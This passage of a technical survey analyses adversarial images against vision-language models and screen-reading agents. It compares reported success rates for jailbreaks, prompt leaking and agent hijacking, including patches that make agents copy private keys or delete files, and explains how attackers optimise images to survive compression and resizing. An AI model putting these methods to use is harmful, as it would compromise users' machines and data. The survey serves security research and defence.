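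These results are impressive because the outputs were 33 and 52 tokens long and had to be exactly right. With a different screen parser and no random sampling, success rates still ranged from 40% to 98%. In another test, the agent started from an empty desktop and had to open a browser and find the social media site before the researchers inserted the patch into its screenshots. On new screens, one patch worked 67% of the time and the other 42%. The lower rates suggest that the agent's record of earlier steps makes the attack harder.

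EnvInjection's test of new messages is weaker. Wang and colleagues report a separate perturbation for each combination of page, user request and target click, so the rates in the table are for requests the attacker already knew. When they reworded those requests, the rate on one set of pages with the model Gemma-3 was 95.7%, compared with 98.8% for the originals. Tolerating paraphrases is useful to an attacker, but this test doesn't show that a perturbation works with whatever the user types.

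The patch's position can matter even more than the user's request. The AgentHijack patches were optimized for one fixed place on the page. In a control test, a patch made the model write the target command in 11 of 12 trials at that place, but in none of 96 trials at eight surrounding places. Aichberger and colleagues did not face this problem because their desktop patch stayed in the centre and they assumed the malicious post would appear first in the feed. An attacker would have less control over position in a real feed or advertisement slot.

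### When the right output depends on the page

Han and colleagues designed their attack, WebMirage, to allow for a picture changing position on the page. It targets agents that choose among numbered items. An attacker who wants the agent to click on a particular camera can't rely on forcing the words "click 3", because the camera may be item 3 on one visit and item 7 on the next.

They therefore made the target depend on the page, much as the target in Bailey and colleagues' leaking attack depends on the user's message. At each step they rebuilt the page with the attacker's picture in a random position among random competitors, worked out which number the agent's software would give the picture, and used that number in the target. They also adapted three earlier attacks for comparison. The best of these always aimed for the same number and succeeded only 17.4% of the time on average. It was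 bound to fail whenever the number changed, so the comparison reflects the choice of target more than the strength of the optimization.

An agent's model often writes a few sentences of reasoning before its action, which the parser discards. Han and colleagues also analysed each agent's code to find the words that determine the action, and computed the loss only on those words. This removed 87.4% of the target tokens on average.

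They tested only tasks in which the agent, without the attack, had completed the job and chosen a different item, so the success rate without the attack is zero by construction. An agent might still switch items by chance on another run, but the weakest of the other attacks scored only 5% to 10%, so chance can't explain much of the 91.9% success rate. A more serious limitation is that this rate was measured on page arrangements used in the optimization, although the user requests were new.

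Agents that chose the attacker's item usually went on to complete the task with it. SeeAct, one of the agents, clicked the attacker's listing in 90.0% of cases and completed the purchase, booking or selection in 86.9%. The attack was weakest on home-services sites, where it succeeded 69% to 80% of the time, depending on the model. Han and colleagues suggest that the small pictures on those sites limited the attack, and that requests such as finding an experienced babysitter depend more on text than on appearance.

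### From words to consequences

AgentHijack tested five models on all 120 combinations of 15 harmful goals, two web pages and four harmless user tasks. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded at each of three stages: the model wrote the target command, the agent's parser recognized the intended action, and the computer ended up in the state the attacker wanted.

| Model | Target text | Recognized action | Actual effect |
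|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

The patch controlled UI-TARS's text every time but never caused damage. A study that scored only the text would have ranked UI-TARS as the most vulnerable of the five, although it was the safest in practice.

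Part of the loss arises because Liu and colleagues measured the target text on stored screenshots but the other two outcomes on live pages, where rendering, cropping and compression had altered the patch. In many of the remaining failures, the agent wrapped the command in explanation that the parser could not use, kept inspecting the page without acting, or typed the command into the wrong window.

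Even 20.3% may be too high an estimate for everyday use, because all four harmless tasks already required the agent to open a terminal. An agent that was only reading the news would need more steps to run a command. But the figure comes from one attempt per case, whereas an attacker can leave a patch on a page that any number of agents may visit.

When the attack worked, it had the same kinds of effects as ordinary malware. Agents copied private keys to a folder chosen by the attacker, changed configuration files, deleted directories and stopped services, all on isolated test machines. In one run the agent copied the key file and then went back to its assigned installation task, so a user who only checked whether the job was done would not have noticed the attack.

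### Who could carry out such an attack

The attacker needs the model's weights and a place to put the image. EnvInjection requires control of the page's source code, and someone with that control could also change where a button leads. Changing pixels has the advantage that the page looks and works much as before for human visitors. A listing photograph, an advertisement or a social media post is a more realistic starting point, since websites let strangers upload those.

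The attacker also has to know which model the agent uses. Bailey and colleagues' exact-string images never worked on a model they had not been optimized for. An image optimized on LLaVA and InstructBLIP together succeeded 99.8% and 80.6% of the time on those two, but never on a third model, BLIP-2. Aichberger and colleagues found the same pattern within a single model family. One patch worked on three versions of Llama-3.2-Vision but failed on a fourth that had been left out of the optimization. Han and colleagues, however, report that their images transfer to models not used in the optimization. Their images only have to make the agent choose a particular item from those it was already considering, which may transfer more easily than making it output an exact program.

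Aichberger and colleagues argue that an attack with a low success rate would still be dangerous at scale. If hundreds of millions of people used such agents, an attack that worked once in a million attempts would compromise hundreds of machines. They also suggest that a patch could make an agent share the post that contains it, so that the attack would spread by itself, though they did not test this. Both scenarios require either that many people run agents built on the same open models or that attacks transfer to other models better than the researchers found.

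## How large and how visible the change must be

A user jailbreaking their own model can alter the image visibly, but a malicious third party may need it to look ordinary. Researchers have still tested both kinds of attack under tight limits on how much the image can change, and loosening a limit does not always help the attacker.

### Kinds of constraint

Let δ = x − x₀ be the difference between the adversarial image x and the starting image x₀, both with pixel values from 0 to 1. This table pairs constraints with attackers mostly as Bailey and colleagues do.

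| Constraint | What the attacker may change | Who might face it |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change per value (ℓ∞) | every value, by at most ε | someone whose picture must resemble an ordinary one |
| Total distance (ℓ2) | any values, while √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²) ≤ r | the same |
| Fixed patch | one region, by any amount | someone who controls part of a web page that an assistant reads from screenshots |
| Moving patch | one region, wherever it lands | someone who can't control where their picture appears |
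| No limit | everything | a user jailbreaking their own model |

The perturbation budget used so far is the ℓ∞ limit. An ℓ2 limit lets the attacker trade many small changes for a few large ones. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 150,528 values, and changing each by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 12.2. Turning 49 pixels from black to white gives almost the same distance, but the resulting image looks quite different.

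*Agent Smith* (2024) studied a jailbreak image that spreads from one AI agent to another. It also tested changing only a border around the picture, with the border's width as the budget. Borders of six and eight pixels spread the jailbreak about as well as changes to the whole picture at 8/255 and 16/255.

### From 1/255 to no limit

Bailey and colleagues optimized images on LLaVA for each of their four behaviours at several ℓ∞ budgets. A dash marks a budget they did not report.

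| Budget | Exact string | Leaking the user's text | Jailbreak | False fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| 1/255 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 76% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 92% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 99% | 90% | 92% | 10% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 90% | 40% |
| 64/255 | – | – | – | 70% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 64% | 85% |

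For the first three behaviours, nearly all of the gain comes between 2/255 and 4/255. A change of 4/255 is under 2% of the range from black to white. With 100 test requests, the jailbreak rates of 8% and 10% are too close to the 4% baseline to count as an effect.

Strict scoring could make a gradual improvement look like a jump, because a sentence with one wrong character scores zero. But the jailbreak rate, which doesn't depend on exact wording, jumps at the same point. Rounding may explain part of the jump. Bailey and colleagues rounded the pixel values of the finished images to whole levels, which can change a value by up to half a level, or a quarter of the budget at 2/255. We can't tell how much this mattered without success rates for the unrounded images.

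Differences of a few points between neighbouring budgets mean little. The leaking attack did worse at 8/255 than at 4/255, and with 1,000 test instructions this is unlikely to be sampling error. Any image allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so an image with an 80% success rate was available at the larger budget, but the search didn't find one as good.

Making the model accept a false fact required a much larger change to the image. The attack succeeded on 1 of 20 test questions (5%) at 8/255 and 14 (70%) at 64/255. This is probably because changing some answers while leaving others alone is more complicated than forcing the model to output one sentence. Bailey and colleagues also used a different loss, starting image and step size for this behaviour, which may have contributed to the difference.

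### Patches

In the patch experiments, Bailey and colleagues let the pixels inside a square take any value and left the rest of the picture unchanged. For the moving patch, they put the square in a new random place for each training example and again during testing.

| Patch | Share of the picture | Exact string | Leaking the user's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 40 pixels wide | 3% | 0% | 0% |
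| Fixed, 60 pixels | 7% | 95% | 4% |
| Fixed, 80 pixels | 13% | 100% | 79% |
| Fixed, 100 pixels | 20% | 100% | 92% |
| Moving, 120 pixels | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| Moving, 160 pixels | 51% | 98% | 0% |
| Moving, 200 pixels | 80% | 99% | 36% |

A fixed patch covering 7% of the picture could make the model output a chosen sentence, while a moving patch had to cover about half. Making the model copy the user's text took a larger patch in both cases. Bailey and colleagues did not test patches for jailbreaks.

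A patch tuned to one position can stop working when it is moved, partly because the vision encoder divides the image into a fixed grid. A shift of a few pixels changes which parts of the patch fall in each square.

The moving patches also looked different. Some contained readable words from the target sentence, such as "guide" and "download", and one had a shape like the Windows logo. Bailey and colleagues suggest that a patch that has to work anywhere can't exploit quirks of one position, so it develops features that the model processes the same way wherever they appear. The moving patches also held up better against noise and compression. However, a patch limit only restricts where the attacker can make changes, and a viewer would easily notice words and logos across half a picture.

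### Why more room can lower success

Qi and colleagues used their corpus of derogatory sentences to optimize images under three limits on how much the image could change, and also with no limit. The table gives the share of toxicity prompts that produced an answer Perspective API rated as toxic.

| Budget | MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 34.8% | 34.2% | 9.2% |
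| 16/255 | 53.6% | 61.3% | 30.3% |
| 32/255 | 59.4% | 60.2% | 52.3% |
| 64/255 | 67.2% | 59.9% | 51.5% |
| No limit | 66.0% | 55.7% | 50.6% |

MiniGPT-4 levels off at 64/255 and LLaVA at 32/255. InstructBLIP's rate drifts down, but its results varied by three to five points between repeated evaluations, so the drift could be noise.

Results for the hand-judged instructions on MiniGPT-4 are less regular. The rate for disinformation rose at every step, from 58.9% at 16/255 to 91.1% with no limit. The rate for violence and crime peaked at 87.3% at 32/255, and the rate for hostility to humanity fell from 73.3% at 32/255 to 53.3% at 64/255, though that category has only three instructions. On the 1,000 hostile opening messages, all three automatic raters also flagged the most answers at 32/255. The reward model gave low scores to 56.5% of answers there and 43.7% at 64/255, a drop too large to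 come from the choice of messages. But Qi and colleagues report only one image per budget, so the 64/255 image may just have been a poor one.

The last row of the table also differs from the others in two ways, because its images had no budget and started from random noise instead of a photograph of a panda.

A looser limit on changes to the image can't raise the lowest loss an attacker could reach. If success falls, either the search found a worse image or a lower loss stopped producing better answers. Bailey and colleagues attribute their drop from 92% to 64% without a limit to overfitting, where a lower loss only makes the model agree without giving a useful answer. Their other results support this explanation. Removing the limit did not reduce success when the target text was exactly what the attacker wanted, as with the exact string and the leaked text. It reduced success only for the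 jailbreak, whose target was just the opening of an answer.

Bailey and colleagues, however, kept whichever version of the image did best on 25 validation requests, so they should have been able to pick one from before the overfitting began. GPT-3.5 judged the validation answers, and it may have accepted answers that agreed to a request without fulfilling it, which the researchers later rejected by hand.

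*Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking* (2025) avoids the problem of different starting images by using the same panda image for every run. On InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5, success generally rose as the limit on pixel changes increased to 64/255, then fell slightly at 255/255, which is no limit. The paper also suggests overfitting as an explanation. The drop is small, but it probably isn't just an effect of starting from noise.

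No single budget is "enough" for a given model. Bailey and colleagues reached a 76% jailbreak rate at 4/255 on a LLaVA with a LLaMA-2-13B-Chat backbone, while Qi and colleagues got toxic answers to 30.3% of prompts at 16/255 on a model with the same backbone. The two studies used different tests and different losses, and the loss can matter a lot. *Seeing No Evil* (Li, Ren and Zhu, 2026) added terms to the loss that act on the model's attention, and success at 8/255 rose from 45.7% to 59.0%.

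A larger perturbation budget barely raises the success rate on some models. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) tried to make models misdescribe pictures, for example by calling a tank an ambulance. Success passed 45% on Granite-Vision at the larger budgets but stayed near 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision at every budget. These attacks were not jailbreaks, and Rahmatullaev and colleagues did jailbreak Phi-3.5-Vision with images, so the 2% doesn't mean the model is safe from other attacks.

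### Whether ε measures visibility

Bailey and colleagues call their images "barely perceptible" in one place and imperceptible in another, but they report no test with human viewers. Usually the only evidence that a change is invisible is a small ε, which is a poor guide because visibility also depends on what the picture contains and what pattern the changes make.

Two common measures try to do better. SSIM (structural similarity) compares small windows of the two pictures. For windows a and b,

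SSIM(a, b) = [(2μ_a μ_b + C₁)(2σ_ab + C₂)] / [(μ_a² + μ_b² + C₁)(σ_a² + σ_b² + C₂)]

where μ is the mean brightness, σ² is the variance, σ_ab is the covariance of the two windows, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants (usually 6.5 and 58.5 on the 0 to 255 scale). The score for a picture is the average over all windows, and 1 means identical. LPIPS passes both pictures through a neural network and measures how far apart its internal features are, so 0 means identical and higher is worse.

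The SSIM values below are for three invented changes to a window with a mean brightness of 100. Each one alters every pixel by exactly 16 levels, so all three have the same ε and ℓ2 distance.

| Change | SSIM |
|---|---|
| Random noise on a flat area, such as clear sky | 0.19 |
| The same noise on a busy area (standard deviation 50), such as gravel | 0.95 |
| The flat area made evenly brighter | 0.99 |

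An attacker who can choose the picture should therefore choose a busy one. *VIP* (2025), which uses adversarial changes to hide private content from vision-language models, got better image quality from attacks with no fixed budget than from attacks with a budget of 0.2 (51/255). The paper attributes this to texture, since a single budget for the whole picture can visibly damage flat areas. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) instead gives different regions of the picture different budgets.

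Many researchers treat 8/255 as a reasonable compromise. *Chain of Attack* (2024), on attacks that transfer between models, recommends roughly this budget because larger ones work better but look worse. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), which is not about jailbreaks, measured how much 8/255 alters a picture. The mean SSIM was 0.892. The mean LPIPS was 0.067, compared with 0.006 for saving the picture as a high-quality JPEG and 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing. The paper does not claim the adversarial change is invisible, and on a minority of pictures it was visible on close inspection.

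The crop scored worse than the attack on both SSIM and LPIPS, although few people would notice a missing strip two pixels wide. These measures are imperfect too, because they are sensitive to small shifts that a viewer would ignore. They also compare the picture with the original, which a victim normally doesn't have. Without the original, someone who sees a slightly grainy photograph on a web page may assume it is just poor quality.

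### Putting similarity into the loss

The full loss in *JaiLIP*, with its penalty on pixel changes, is

L(x) = (1/n) · Σ_i (x_i − x₀,ᵢ)² + c · L_model(x)

The first term is the squared ℓ2 distance divided by n. L_model is the cross-entropy on 66 derogatory sentences, and c sets the attack's weight relative to the similarity. This objective is appealing in theory because a pixel should change only if the change lowers the model's loss enough to outweigh the added distance.

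How much restraint this gives depends on c, which was 0.01 for BLIP-2 and 1 for MiniGPT-4. At 0.01, lowering the model's loss by 1 pays for a typical change of about 26 levels per value. At 1, it pays for 255 levels, which is every value in the picture going from black to white. So on MiniGPT-4 the penalty hardly restrains the attack at all. The paper gives similarity scores only for BLIP-2, where it compares the method with ordinary PGD:

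| BLIP-2 | SSIM | LPIPS | Toxic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | – | – | 33.7% |
| PGD, 16/255 | 0.598 | 0.478 | 62.8% |
| PGD, 32/255 | 0.313 | 0.660 | 64.0% |
| PGD, 64/255 | 0.131 | 0.851 | 61.5% |
| JaiLIP | 0.474 | 0.628 | 69.2% |

The paper's own measurements don't support its description of the JaiLIP image as imperceptible and visually comparable to the 16/255 image. The JaiLIP image's SSIM falls between those of the 16/255 and 32/255 images, slightly closer to the first, and its LPIPS of 0.628 is almost as bad as the 32/255 image's. That LPIPS is also about nine times the score of the 8/255 images that *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* declined to call invisible. The ratio is rough because the two papers used different pictures, but the gap is very large.

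JaiLIP's lead in toxicity is more plausible, though not secure. On BLIP-2 it is about five points over the best PGD run, with no error margins. On MiniGPT-4, JaiLIP scored 66.4% and the best PGD run 57.1%. But Qi and colleagues reached 67.2% with PGD on a MiniGPT-4 that used a different version of Vicuna, so the PGD runs JaiLIP beat may have been weak.

The paper also tests the attack on questions about transport, such as how to evade traffic cameras, using images optimized on 130 harmful responses. GPT-5 rated the answers to 150 questions. The rate of harmful answers rose from 30.00% to 75.33% on BLIP-2 and from 46.67% to 84.67% on MiniGPT-4. This test has no PGD comparison, so it does not show whether the similarity penalty helped.

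### Does stealth cost success?

In the PGD runs on BLIP-2, raising the limit on pixel changes from 16/255 to 64/255 made the image look much worse without making the attack more successful. Bailey and colleagues' jailbreak also worked better at 8/255 than with no limit. For these attacks, making the change harder to see reduces success only when the limit is very small. The false-fact attack, however, worked well only with large changes.

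Kao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Great Contradiction Showdown*, argue that the conflict is fundamental. They start from Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. Suppose the attacker wants a particular harmful response X from a finite set 𝒳 and supplies a text Y₁ and an image Y₂. The probability that the model outputs something else is at least

P_e ≥ [H(X) − I(X; Y₁, Y₂) − 1] / log₂|𝒳|

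H(X) is the uncertainty, in bits, about which response the attacker wants, and I(X; Y₁, Y₂) is how many bits the text and image together reveal about that response. The example set is a list of 1,730 offensive terms, so log₂|𝒳| is about 10.8. If H(X) is 10 bits and the inputs reveal only 2, the model must fail to produce the wanted response at least 65% of the time. If the inputs reveal 9 bits, the lower bound on the failure rate is zero.

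The inequality is sound, but it puts no useful limit on how small or how hard to see the change to the image can be. In the attacks described here, the user normally types the harmful request in plain words. The text already specifies which answer is wanted, so the image only has to prevent a refusal.

Kao and colleagues connect the bound to stealth through the entropy gap, the difference in randomness between two parts of an image. They claim that minimizing this gap also minimizes the information that the inputs carry. That doesn't follow in general, because two halves of a page of text can be equally random and still carry a great deal of information.

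Their experiments are more useful, although they mostly involve pictures containing written words or generated scenes. They built a detector that splits a picture in two many times and records the largest entropy gap between the two parts. Its AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was between 0.96 and 0.99 on HADES, an earlier attack, and between 0.45 and 0.62 on SAW, an attack they designed to be stealthy.

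There is only thin evidence that stealthier attacks must succeed less often. On Gemini, HADES succeeded 25% of the time and the stealthier SAW 17%, which fits such a tradeoff, but the two attacks differ in many other ways, and both scored 1% on GPT-4o. On LLaVA-1.5, SAW averaged 39% and Qi and colleagues' optimized image 36%, compared with 34% for no attack.

Kao and colleagues tested the detector on SAW, HADES and the images in MM-SafetyBench. A gradient attack that changes every pixel by a few levels would probably be harder to detect, because it adds randomness to both halves of the picture. An adversarial patch in one corner should be easier to detect.

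## Whether the image survives resizing, compression and noise

An attacker optimizes the exact pixel values of an adversarial image, but software often changes those values before the image reaches the vision encoder. A user jailbreaking their own model can avoid most of these changes by saving the image in a lossless format at the encoder's input size. A malicious third party usually can't, because the image passes through websites, browsers and other people's software on its way to the model.

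### From the file to the vision encoder

Few pictures go through every step in this table, and the order varies.

| Step | What the software does | Effect on an optimized pattern |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | re-saves the picture as a smaller file | removes much of the fine detail |
| Decoding | turns the file into whole levels from 0 to 255 | the decimals from the optimization are gone |
| Resizing | computes each new pixel from several old ones | neighbouring changes blend and can cancel |
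| Cropping or padding | cuts the edges or adds blank borders | part of the pattern disappears, or the rest shifts against the encoder's grid |
| Tiling | cuts a large picture into pieces for the encoder | the cuts split the pattern at places that depend on the picture's size |
| Normalization | subtracts a fixed mean from each colour and divides by a fixed number | none, if the attacker includes it in the gradient calculation |

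Suppose the software halves a picture's width and height by replacing each block of four pixels with their average. All four pixels start at 100, and the attack's budget lets it change each one by up to 8 levels. If it changes them to 108, 92, 92 and 108, the average is still 100, so resizing removes the change completely. Brightening all four to 108 raises the average to 108, and the full change survives. PGD does not favor the second change, because its sign step moves each pixel separately and both changes use the full budget.

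JPEG compression also removes fine patterns. It describes each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a sum of 64 waves, divides the strength of each wave by a fixed number and rounds the result. The divisors are generally larger for finer waves, which people hardly notice. In a checkerboard of +4 and −4 levels on flat grey, the finest wave has a strength of about 26. The standard table at quality 50 divides this by 99, so it rounds to zero, as do the checkerboard's weaker waves. At quality 90 the divisor is about 20, and the wave survives with a strength of 20. Many programs also store colour at half the resolution, which averages colour changes much as in the four-pixel example.

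### Images optimized without regard to processing

Li and colleagues measured how fragile an adversarial image can be. They tested two images on Qwen-VL, which takes 448 by 448 pixel inputs, using the 100 requests in JailbreakBench. They optimized one image with the standard loss and the other with their own loss, which adds attention terms.

| Processing | Standard loss | With attention terms |
|---|---|---|
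| None | 61% | 92% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 5% | 6% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 6% | 6% |
| Slight blur (3 by 3 pixels) | 8% | 9% |
| Shrinking to 0.9 and back | 7% | 10% |
| Cropping to 90% and enlarging | 9% | 7% |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.02 | 67% | 91% |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.05 | 5% | 19% |
| Brightness and contrast up 10% | 6% | 85% |
| Brightness and contrast down 10% | 6% | 16% |

Saving the image as a high-quality JPEG, which most people couldn't tell from the original, removed nearly all of the effect. The test did not include an ordinary picture for comparison, so the remaining 6% may be no higher than the rate with one.

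Both images tolerated mild noise much better than mild smoothing. Smoothing removes the adversarial pattern itself. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 shifts a typical value by about 5 levels, but the shifts are random, so their effects on the loss mostly cancel. If the derivatives for all 602,112 of Qwen-VL's input values were the same size, moving every value 16 levels in its best direction would change the loss about 2,400 times as much as this noise typically does. This estimate assumes that the gradient stays constant, however, and by the same arithmetic the stronger noise should also have been harmless, yet it cut success to 5% and 19%.

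Li and colleagues suggest that their image is more robust because its changes are spread evenly over the picture. That doesn't explain why the same image kept 85% after a 10% increase in brightness and contrast but only 16% after a 10% decrease. With only one image per loss, the 85% could be due to chance.

Bailey and colleagues made exact-string images for LLaVA under different constraints and measured their success at varying levels of noise and JPEG compression. Moving patches kept working under heavy noise and heavy compression. Among images with a per-pixel budget, those with larger budgets tolerated more noise, as one would expect when the pattern is stronger relative to the noise. Bailey and colleagues don't claim the same for compression.

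None of these images had been optimized to withstand noise or compression. Bailey and colleagues suspect that the readable words and shapes in the moving patches make the attack work, since a person can still read them through noise. But the moving patches that worked covered at least half of the picture, compared with a fifth or less for the fixed patches, so size could account for some of the difference.

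The noise test added random numbers between 0 and a maximum a, so it also brightened the picture by a/2 on average, ignoring clipping. This brightening could have caused some of the failures, since changing the brightness and contrast made the images much less effective on Qwen-VL.

DiffPure, a more elaborate defence, adds noise to the image and then uses an image generator to remove it. Qi and colleagues tested it on MiniGPT-4 in twelve settings. In nine of them, it brought the share of toxic outputs to between 30% and 39%, near the 34.8% baseline for clean images. In the other three, the share stayed at 48% to 50%. They had not optimized the images against DiffPure, and they warn that an attacker who did so might defeat it.

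### Averaging the loss over random processing

An attacker who can't predict the exact processing can optimize the image for many versions of it. This method, expectation over transformations, replaces the loss L(x) with its average over a distribution T of processing steps:

L_EOT(x) = E_{t∼T}[L(t(x))] ≈ (1/m) · [L(t₁(x)) + … + L(t_m(x))]

Here each t is one version of the processing, such as a resize to a random size followed by a random shift. The attacker draws m versions at each step and averages their gradients.

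Take the block of four pixels again, and suppose that the software averages it half of the time. The derivatives below are invented.

| | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C | Pixel D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative without averaging | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.5 |
| Derivative with averaging | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Mean of the two | −0.55 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Step | brighten | brighten | brighten | brighten |

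Without averaging, the attack would brighten pixels A and D and darken B and C, and the changes would cancel whenever the software shrank the picture. When the software averages the block, all four pixels have the same derivative because each contributes equally to the one pixel the model receives. The combined gradient brightens all four, and that change remains after the picture is shrunk.

Each step of the method takes m forward and backward passes through the model. With ten versions per step, the corpus attack on MiniGPT-4 would take about 65 hours instead of six and a half. An attacker can instead draw one version per step, which keeps each step fast but makes the gradient noisier, so the optimization may need more steps. As with universal images, an image optimized over many versions may also be weaker under any one of them than an image made for that version alone.

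Rahmatullaev and colleagues added fresh noise at every step so that the image would survive rounding, a simple case of this method in which t(x) is x plus the noise. They recomputed the noise level at each step from the difference between the current image and its saved copy. They don't report success rates with and without the noise, so its benefit is hard to judge. *VisInject* (2026) uses the same noise technique so that its images still work as PNG files, but its default settings leave out crops and blur.

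### Processing steps without a gradient

Expectation over transformations needs a gradient through every transformation t, but some steps don't have a useful one. Rounding turns both 100.3 and 100.4 into 100, so a tiny change in the input usually doesn't change the output, and the derivative is zero almost everywhere. Backpropagation through the rounding step would return a zero gradient for every pixel.

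The attacker can run the real step forwards and use the derivatives of a smooth substitute, s, on the way back:

∇ₓL(t(x)) ≈ J_s(x)ᵀ · ∇_z L(z), with z = t(x)

J_s(x) is the matrix of derivatives of s. For rounding, the usual substitute is s(x) = x, which passes the gradient through unchanged. This adds almost no computation and is fairly accurate, since rounding moves a value by at most half a level. The same substitute works for the rounding inside JPEG compression, because the rest of the calculation is differentiable apart from some clipping. At low quality, however, the rounding erases whole wave patterns, and the approximate gradient is computed as if they were still there.

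Other steps need a better substitute, such as the network that Wang and colleagues trained to imitate a monitor's colour conversion. Attackers can also replace t with s in both the forward and backward passes, which is simpler but means they optimize the image for processing that differs from the real processing.

Resizing is differentiable in principle, but the usual image software runs outside the system that computes gradients, so Carlini and colleagues rebuilt the models they attacked. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, found that Qwen2.5-VL's image processor blocks gradients, so they optimized images through differentiable equivalents and tested them with the original processor. This test matters because optimization can exploit the substitute, as it did with one of Rando and colleagues' approximations of Chameleon's tokenizer.

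### Random transformations and smoothness in UltraBreak

Cui and colleagues built random transformations into UltraBreak, mainly so that the image would transfer to other models. At every step they placed the image, 224 pixels wide, on a blank background at a random offset of up to 112 pixels, rotated it by up to 15 degrees either way and scaled it by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2. With A for this operation and l, r and s for the random location, rotation and scale, they minimized

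L(x) = E_{l,r,s}[L_sem(A(x, l, r, s))] + λ · TV(x)

summed over the training requests, where L_sem is their semantic loss. The second term, total variation, penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(x) = Σ_{i,j} √[(x_{i+1,j} − x_{i,j})² + (x_{i,j+1} − x_{i,j})²]

In a checkerboard of +8 and −8 levels, each pixel differs from its neighbours by 16 levels and adds about 23 to the sum. An evenly brightened area adds nothing except at its edges. The penalty therefore discourages the fine patterns that averaging and JPEG compression remove. Cui and colleagues also rescaled the pixel values to keep the attack from relying on extreme values.

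They drew one random transformation per step, so a step cost about as much as in an ordinary attack, and they ran 1,300 steps. The ablation removes the transformations, the rescaling and the smoothness penalty together:

| | Qwen2-VL, SafeBench | Qwen2-VL, AdvBench | Other models, SafeBench | Other models, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the constraints | 89.84% | 63.27% | 51.99% | 29.86% |
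| With the constraints | 81.59% | 72.69% | 71.83% | 57.64% |

Cui and colleagues optimized the image on Qwen2-VL, where the constraints lowered the success rate on one benchmark and raised it on the other. The constraints helped a great deal on the four other models. On those models, the reworded requests alone succeeded 40.79% and 25.48% of the time on the two benchmarks. Adding the unconstrained image raised these rates by 11 and 4 percentage points, while adding the constrained image raised them by 31 and 32.

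A separate test varied λ, the weight of the smoothness penalty, on two of the other models, using SafeBench:

| Weight λ | Qwen-VL | GLM-4.1V |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.27% | 70.48% |
| 0.2 | 77.78% | 66.98% |
| 0.5 (used in UltraBreak) | 72.70% | 66.03% |
| 1 | 65.40% | 60.95% |

The penalty clearly helped on Qwen-VL, but GLM-4.1V did best without it. Averaged over these two models, the attack success rate was 48.4% without any of the constraints, 65.9% with the transformations and rescaling, and 69.4% when the penalty was added at the chosen weight. Most of the gain therefore came from the transformations, the rescaling or both.

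Images optimized without constraints had no visible structure. Random transformations produced patterns that looked like text, and the smoothness penalty made these patterns more coherent. Bailey and colleagues' moving patches developed words under similar conditions, which makes it more likely that varying the position produces them. Cui and colleagues argue that such patterns carry over between models because developers train many of these models to read text in pictures.

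Cui and colleagues measured transfer to other models but don't report testing JPEG compression or resizing after the optimization. Their image should tolerate modest resizing because the optimization included random scaling, but any claim about its tolerance for compression would be a guess.

Some adversarial images survive strong compression. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) attacks two robot-control models by using a diffusion model to alter their input images, without the usual limit on the size of the changes. At JPEG quality 10, which leaves visible blocks in a picture, the attack still succeeded 90% of the time on one model and 100% on the other. Without an attack, the success criterion was met 23% and 14% of the time, which suggests that it is easier to meet than a jailbreak. Still, a pattern that survives quality 10 can't depend much on fine detail.

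### Models that adapt to the picture's size

Older models such as LLaVA-1.5 resize or pad every picture to one fixed square. According to *Shape and Substance* (2026), newer models such as LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL adapt to the picture's own shape. In the tiling version of this approach, the software chooses a grid of m by n tiles that distorts the picture least, and adds a shrunken copy of the whole picture:

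N = m · n + 1

A tall smartphone photograph typically gives a 1 by 2 grid and three pieces in total, and a square document gives a 2 by 2 grid and five pieces.

Tiling helps an attacker by keeping more of the original detail, so a fine pattern is more likely to reach the encoder. But the model also receives a shrunken copy made from the same pixels, in which neighbouring changes blend. If a website crops the picture to a different shape, the software may choose another grid and cut the pattern in new places.

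Chen and colleagues showed that small changes to an image can survive the processor of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that adapts to image size. Their attack, with a budget of 4/255, made the model answer questions about images wrongly rather than jailbreaking it. The table gives the model's accuracy on 100 to 150 questions from each of three benchmarks.

| | V* | MMVP | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 42.0% | 72.7% | 56.0% |
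| Random changes | 29.0% | 54.0% | 30.0% |
| Optimized changes | 8.7% | 10.9% | 18.3% |

Random changes alone lowered accuracy by 13 to 26 percentage points, so part of the drop didn't depend on the optimization. The optimized changes lowered accuracy much further on V* and MMVP, but by only another 12 points on MMStar.

This test used the model's normal processing, with no extra compression or resizing beforehand. The AgentHijack patches were cropped and compressed on live pages, and they worked less often there than on stored screenshots, though badly formatted commands caused part of the drop.

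## How model design and safety training affect vulnerability

Most choices about a vision-language model's encoder, connector, backbone and refusal training have made little difference to an attacker who has the weights. Early fusion is the main exception, because an early-fusion model converts the image into discrete tokens and the gradient can't pass through that step.

### How far the image has to move

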